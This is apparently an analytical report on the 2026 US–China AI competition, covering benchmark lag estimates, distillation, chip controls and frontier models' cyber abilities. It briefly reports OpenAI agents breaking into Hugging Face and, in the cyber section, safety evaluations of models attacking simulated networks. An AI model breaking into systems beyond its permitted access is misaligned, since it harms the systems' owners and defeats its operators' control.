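The clearest change in the second half of 2026 was in how Chinese officials and official media talked about losing control of AI. They had touched on the subject before. In a February interview, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence (Jin 2026, *Superintelligence development*). In July, Xi asked at the World AI Conference in Shanghai how safety could be guaranteed once algorithms take part in decisions, and called for AI that stays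 "safe and controllable".

Days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"). Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety and asked leading companies to fit their models with guardrails, rather than using the incident to argue that China needed equally powerful hacking models. But Zhong also insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer, and criticised Europe for regulating too strictly.

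In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. VandeHei wrote the same month that China doesn't get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI" and fears mainly for the regime. Chen Yixin, the head of the security ministry, had just warned about AI-driven "cognitive warfare" and threats to "political security", which partly supports VandeHei's claim. But the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* contradicted it as a general statement on 16 November, when it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

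jacquesthibs quotes Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article may express the journal's opinion and not a new policy, and it didn't call for slowing down.

If Chinese leaders now believe in an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, they could become keener on an agreement with Washington or keener to build such machines first. This idea, which comes from I. J. Good, is the main reason both to fear losing control of AI and to think that a short lead could be decisive. Three days after the *Qiushi* article appeared, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's own short account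 of the meeting adds little detail.

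## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones overall throughout 2026. Estimates of the gap ranged from about 3% to nine months. The gap changed during the year, but much of that range comes from people measuring different things.

### What a 3% gap means

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared the two countries' top models on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Users type a request and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. These votes determine each model's score, much as chess federations rate players from their games. The top American model scored 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%.

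The percentage means nothing, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without making any model better or worse. Only the difference in points matters. A model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of comparisons equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 39-point gap, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

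That is close to a tie, and it may fairly reflect everyday chatbot use. But when both models can handle a request easily, users choose by tone, length or layout, so their choices don't reflect harder skills such as proving theorems.

Other percentages probably come from test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10–15% over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By 9 October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages shrink as both sides approach full marks. If one model scores 98% and another 95%, the gap is about 3%, but the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

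### Counting the lag in months

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap as a length of time. Its index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the models' scores. The index can compare models that took different tests, and it gives more credit for success on harder ones. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

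Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones over the period from January to May 2026. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing the two countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The open models were behind by an average of eight points and four months. These figures look inconsistent, because Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points should take about seven months.

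The difference comes from how one decides that a model has caught up. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.0. There are at least three ways to date that score:

1. On a straight line fitted to the American frontier, 151.0 corresponds to the end of August 2025, which gives a lag of seven and a half months.
2. The real frontier moves in jumps. The best American model scored 150.3 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1. Kimi K2.6 therefore beat everything available on 17 November, and the lag is five months.
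3. The scores are uncertain, and those of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro have overlapping error ranges. If they count as a tie, Kimi K2.6 was level with the frontier until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and the lag is just over four months.

Epoch AI gets its average of four months with a rule like the third. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as caught up if it leads in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it requires the open model's score to be higher, the average rises to six months. Most of the remaining difference from seven months is probably due to the jumps and to the frontier rising faster than usual that winter. Six months is the better summary, because the 5% rule can count an open model as caught up even when it probably still trails.

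### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The choice of tests can matter more than the definition. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed American models differ by a factor of four.

| Basis | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
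| US government tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the government tests, which used nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI 2026). GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

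DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, including all three mathematics contests. It was more than 30 points behind on the others:

- hacking puzzles (32% against 71%)
- abstract reasoning puzzles (46% against 79%)
- a secret test of translating programs into other programming languages (44% against 78%)

CAISI's method gives half of the total weight to the three benchmarks where DeepSeek did worst. It weights each field equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks carries a fifth of the total, while each mathematics contest carries a fifteenth. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants America to be ahead. It estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks, and outsiders can't check a secret test.

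CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by eight months seems about right, and most of the objections to it have good answers. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The mathematics contests could hardly separate the models, since both got nearly everything right. Secret questions can't leak into a model's training data, which is a real worry with public ones. Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use CAISI's weights, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150.

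The 2.2-month figure is less convincing. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages a selection of benchmarks. The company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 points, Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, turned such scores into lags by matching each open model to an equally capable closed one. It matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model from February. But Anthropic had released the stronger Opus 4.6 twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, so the match doesn't show that DeepSeek had reached the February frontier.

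### Kimi K3

The strongest evidence that China was catching up came on 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. On 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index and first on a ranking of web page design.

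scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked at what those 35 benchmarks covered. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of them. There was no serious mathematics beyond a few general tests, and nothing on very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding but not overall.

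By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 trailed American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. The Epoch estimate used a preliminary score. Epoch later gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, which still puts it between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

Kimi K3 shortened China's lag by about a month between April and July. The best Chinese model in April, Kimi K2.6, had been 5.1 to 6.4 months behind by the same method. Comparing Kimi K3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro would suggest a gain of more than three months, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than Kimi K2.6.

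These lags are all backward-looking: they measure how long ago American frontier models were at China's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to reach today's American frontier, and it will be longer if China is improving more slowly. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. Such forecasts from trend lines are fragile. The same exercise on the Artificial Analysis index projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027, but by December that looked far less likely.

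Neither kind of lag shows what would happen if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, point out that some of what Chinese models can do is derived from American ones, so Chinese companies might slow down too.

### The gap from October to December

On 27 October, less than three weeks after *China Daily* reported a 3% gap, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index. The best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese one 46, a gap of 21%, much wider than on the earlier version. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45%, and 55%, with some overlap, to complicated tasks that a model carries out as an agent.

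The newest index scores are from 8 December 2026, in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("All Chinese Models Drop Out of the Top 10: Has the US-China AI Gap Widened Again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places, and several of their second-tier models outscored every Chinese flagship.

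Huxiu contrasts the 18-point gap with a four-point gap in January, but those figures come from different versions of the index. The change since late October is better evidence, because the test stayed the same. In six weeks the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

Six weeks is a short period, though, and the gap always looks widest just after the leader releases new models. OpenAI and Google had both done so in mid-November, whereas in July the timing had favoured China. Z.ai's next flagship was also late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A new Chinese flagship could quickly close part of the gap, but the widening was probably real.

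The 18-point gap is hard to convert into months without knowing when an American model first reached 47 on the new version. That happened before 27 October, when the top American score was already 58, so the lag was more than six weeks, and probably much more. Dan Wang, a writer on China, put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November. Two weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Wang doesn't explain how he got his range, but it is consistent with a lag of about five months in July that had since grown.

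### What public comparisons miss

Companies don't release everything they have. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public couldn't use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, three and a half months later. Such delays make the measured lag too short only if American labs hold models back for longer than Chinese labs do. scaling01 thinks American labs do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and thinks this could add about a month to the lag.

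Public tests also tend to overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Epoch lists this and unreleased models as reasons its estimate of the gap may be too low.

Models that score similarly on short tests can differ widely on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it only 13% of the time. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, which usually weakens the effect, but recent results are consistent with it. Huxiu reports that on the new index's test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and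 most of the open models scored below 10%. On realistic software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then the best open model, scored 28%. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes a milder version of the pattern in British government tests of hacking ability, where open models were four to seven months behind on narrow tasks and somewhat further behind on long ones.

Rankings by ability also leave out cost. In May CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. But by December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis tests at an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens to finish the same job. Huxiu concludes that Chinese models have almost lost their price advantage,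 but GLM-5.4 is the only Chinese model whose cost it gives.

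## Whether a lead in models can be kept

From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, although American companies had far more chips and money. Those resources let American labs make discoveries faster, but copying a discovery takes less work than making it, so Chinese labs stayed fairly close. America could widen its lead by speeding up its research or by making the results harder to copy.

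### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret. It also hid most of the model's reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But it published graphs showing that o1's scores on a mathematics contest rose steadily with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and with more time to reason.

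Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly equalled o1 in mathematics and programming contests. DeepSeek gave away the weights and published a paper describing its method, which is simple in outline:

1. Start with a model that already predicts text well.
2. Give it a problem whose answer a computer can check, and have it write a batch of solutions.
3. Adjust the model so that solutions which scored above the batch's average become more likely.
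4. Repeat with a great many problems.

DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its success rate on one mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and distillation may have improved the model DeepSeek started from. But customers couldn't see the full reasoning of OpenAI's o1, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied it.

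Knowing that reinforcement learning worked on this scale probably helped DeepSeek most. Many research groups had been trying to make models reason, and all of them could see from OpenAI's graphs which approach to use their chips on. Export controls can't stop this kind of knowledge from spreading. A company could prevent it only by saying very little about what its new product can do, which would make the product hard to sell.

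OpenAI still benefited from going first. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with a model that OpenAI was about to replace, since OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.

### Papers, people and theft

Published papers and open weights help leaders as well as followers. American developers can read about DeepSeek's methods without revealing their own, and anyone can build on a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch. Less may be shared in future, since Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

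Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. On balance this probably favours America. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers move to American labs for the higher salaries, the compute and the colleagues. Some go the other way, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI.

Theft could erase a lead much faster. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying weights or research secrets. The paper also says the labs are not on course to withstand spies working for a state. If China stole the weights, it would have the model that day, but it would still need chips to run it and would need to understand how the developers had trained it to build the next one. Stolen research secrets might therefore be more useful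 in the long run than stolen weights.

### How much distillation explains

The most detailed accusation of distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell its model Claude in China, but it says three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

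The labs bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

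The labs wanted more than answers to copy. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced training examples of step-by-step thought. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria. Those grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, including for tasks such as essay writing that an automatic test can't easily check.

Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. If the average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, they would contain 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but it can replace some of the costly work that comes afterwards, where a small amount of data can help a lot. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek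 reports turning small, ordinary models into good reasoners with 800,000 examples written by R1.

Better data also seems to matter more than outsiders often assume. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny by frontier standards, and the tests were easy. But if data matters as much at the frontier, training on answers bought from a rival's model is a good way to catch up.

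Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures show that Chinese labs tried hard to extract these capabilities, but they don't show how much the labs' models improved as a result. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, since it wants to stop competitors from using Claude this way. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, because American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones.

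Distillation can't explain all of China's progress. DeepSeek and Moonshot both found ways to make attention use less computation, which they couldn't have learned from Claude because a model's answers don't reveal how it was designed. And a model that only imitates another model will usually stay somewhat behind it. Z.ai's next flagship arrived late after American companies got better at blocking distillation, which suggests that distillation had sped up Chinese labs by something like months rather than years.

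### How chip controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and at first the US government refused applications by default. Under the foreign direct product rule, a company in Taiwan that makes chips with American technology may need a licence too. Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. China can't buy the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits, and Anthropic says China also can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running.

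Any limit on chips gives companies a reason to design products just below it. Nvidia did this with the H20, and in early 2025 three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million of them for over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The rules loosened in December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department now considers each sale separately, and the government takes 25% of the revenue (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*).

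The Institute for Progress estimates that clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200 clusters in training. A Chinese lab with enough H200s could therefore build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50% more money. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

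Smuggling is another gap. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Pensalwar estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese army now hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress in December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, because the law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for export controls, announced a rule meant to close this route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence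 Technology*, 2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than anyone would use to train a frontier model. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder to split a training run into small pieces. Chinese firms could still run finished models by renting less than the threshold in many unconnected data centres.

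The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chinese models released before the spring will therefore provide little evidence of whether the rule works.

### What the compute ratio buys

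Wang puts total American compute at about seven times China's, and Parrack at about nine times. Estimates of the gap in chip production are much larger. Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress figures that compare the two countries' output for 2026 in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. They put America's at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to one.

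The US and China are closer in total compute than in chip production because China has bought, smuggled and rented so many American chips. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. If Washington really could cut China off from American chips, the ratio of total compute would gradually move towards the ratio of production.

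Having nine times the chips yields less than nine times the progress, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a lab that can run ten times as many at once also tries less promising ideas. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that its research is perhaps 1.9 times as fast as a result when their models are equally capable. Research speed in this estimate rises with roughly the square root of compute, so doubling the compute ratio from 3.5 to 7 would raise the speed advantage only from 1.9 to about 2.7.

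*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a different argument that the ratio matters less than it seems. It argues that China needs only enough chips for one very large training run to train a frontier model, just as a country doesn't need as many nuclear weapons as its rival to deter it. When the biggest American clusters had around 100,000 chips, China had enough to match them. But CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A lab also needs compute for experiments before the training run and for serving customers afterwards.

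### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say they push China to make its own chips. This is plausible, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and engineers who know how to use its products. Blablová and Rahman find that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures of computing power and data transfer.

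Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. More demand for Huawei's chips also doesn't supply the machines and memory that Huawei lacks. Feith says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that, based on the two companies' plans, the gap could reach 17 times in 2027.

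In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, modelled how many times as much compute America would have in 2030 as Chinese firms could use. The model can be used to explore what would happen if the critics were right. Under looser controls, Chinese firms could rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under tighter controls, Washington would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

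| | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose tighter controls were the only reason China's output grew quickly, which is about the worst case for the controls. America would still have five times China's compute in 2030, the same as with looser controls and slow Chinese growth, and in 2027 it would have 12 times as much instead of seven. So on these figures the controls don't backfire by 2030, even if they have the effect critics fear. They might backfire later, because China would then have a large chip industry that Washington couldn't shut down. That risk matters much less if the decisive years of AI come before 2030 than if the contest lasts decades.

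### Whether AI that does AI research widens the gap

Anthropic's case for a growing lead depends on AI speeding up AI research. Labs already use AI for some of this research, but it is much less clear how much this has sped up progress, let alone whether it widens leads.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

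A backlog of ordinary research could also explain what looks like the start of an explosion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining in early 2026 and then applied two years of human research all at once. A company president described one new model as the product of two years' work, which fits this account. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method.

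A model's capability also depends on more than its pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection when he published the company's loss curve in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two broad indexes of capability have so far shown no counterpart to the sharp break in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers explain the gap (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

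Anthropic's models have been improving faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that METR's graph of them has a recent trend of about 29 points a year, roughly twice the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress had also doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the AI coding agents that many people credit for Anthropic's speedup were too weak to have been the cause. Each company sped up once, and reinforcement learning for reasoning might explain both cases, with Anthropic getting the full benefit a year later. Anthropic's speedup would then be partly another case of catching up.

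METR has also tested public models directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But better results on such tests don't show how much faster a whole lab makes progress.

Followers can also use AI to do research. American labs usually get the best models earlier, but Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models as tools in their own research. Suppose, for illustration, that a model doubled what a lab got out of its compute. If a Chinese lab used that model while its American rival relied on human experts, the American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage would in effect shrink to 1.75-fold. With both labs using the model, the American lab would still share some of the benefit unless it kept the model private, and it would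 lose customers by doing that.

Even a leader that kept all its advances to itself might not pull away, because discoveries tend to get harder. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to make its models twice as efficient, and the better models then double the speed of its research. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it will arrive in nine months, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, it will need 18 months, and progress slows. Nobody knows which case describes AI research, and the answer could change as labs exhaust the easier ideas. More AI researchers also help less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments, which affects the leader as well as the follower.

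### What a steady lag hides

If models improve faster, the same lag in months between the two countries becomes a larger gap in capability. At 14 index points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about eight points. At 28 points a year, close to METR's trend for Anthropic, the same lag is a gap of about 16 points, which is most of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A simple model shows what might keep the lag steady and what might change it. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, and the follower's own research is slower by Parrack's factor of 1.9 and gains it 7.4. To stay eight points behind, the follower has to gain the other 6.6 by copying. If it copies faster when it is further behind, because there is more to copy, these figures imply that it gains about 0.8 points a year from copying for each point it is behind. Changing the figures one at a time then gives the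 gap at which the two sides would settle in each case.

| | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 8 | 7 |
| Both sides' research doubles in speed | 16 | 7 |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 25 | 11 |
| Present pace, but copying is half as effective | 16 | 14 |

If AI speeds up research everywhere, the follower stays seven months behind, but its model falls much further behind in capability. For the lag itself to grow, the leader has to keep the faster research to itself or make copying harder. Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months looks reachable in this model if the US government and the labs can make copying about half as effective, even without self-improving AI. That would be difficult, though, because copying includes learning from published papers and from the mere knowledge that something works, as it did with o1.

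The gap would also respond slowly. At a copying rate of 0.8 a year, it would move only a little over half the way to its new level in the first year, and less if copying becomes harder. So the lag could look much the same through most of 2027 even if the November rule and the crackdown on distillation succeed.

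## What a better model adds to military and cyber power

A lag of a few months is most likely to matter in hacking, where the owner can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Other military uses take longer to adopt, and a better model may be out of date before an army has learned to use it.

### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't release the model to the public. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security,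 was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running that system.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests, published as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

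Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. On about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the lead could be anywhere from three to 13 months.

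The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

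Firefox's developers did much better. Anthropic reports that they fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. According to Epoch AI, they rated the model as highly as an elite security researcher, although it found no new kinds of flaw. A capable team with access to a frontier model could evidently make its product safer within weeks.

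### How much a few months can matter

In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and gave credit for each stage toward taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking (CAISI, 2026). But it never gained full control, while the best models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

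On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the top two finished six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block such work, but Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to attack. The results are preliminary and come from only a few tests.

Kimi K3 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. That was an ordinary lag, but American models had improved so quickly in those five months that some now usually finished the attack, while Kimi K3 rarely did.

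AISI's newest test shows an even sharper change. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra four months later, in November. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168 worth of computing.

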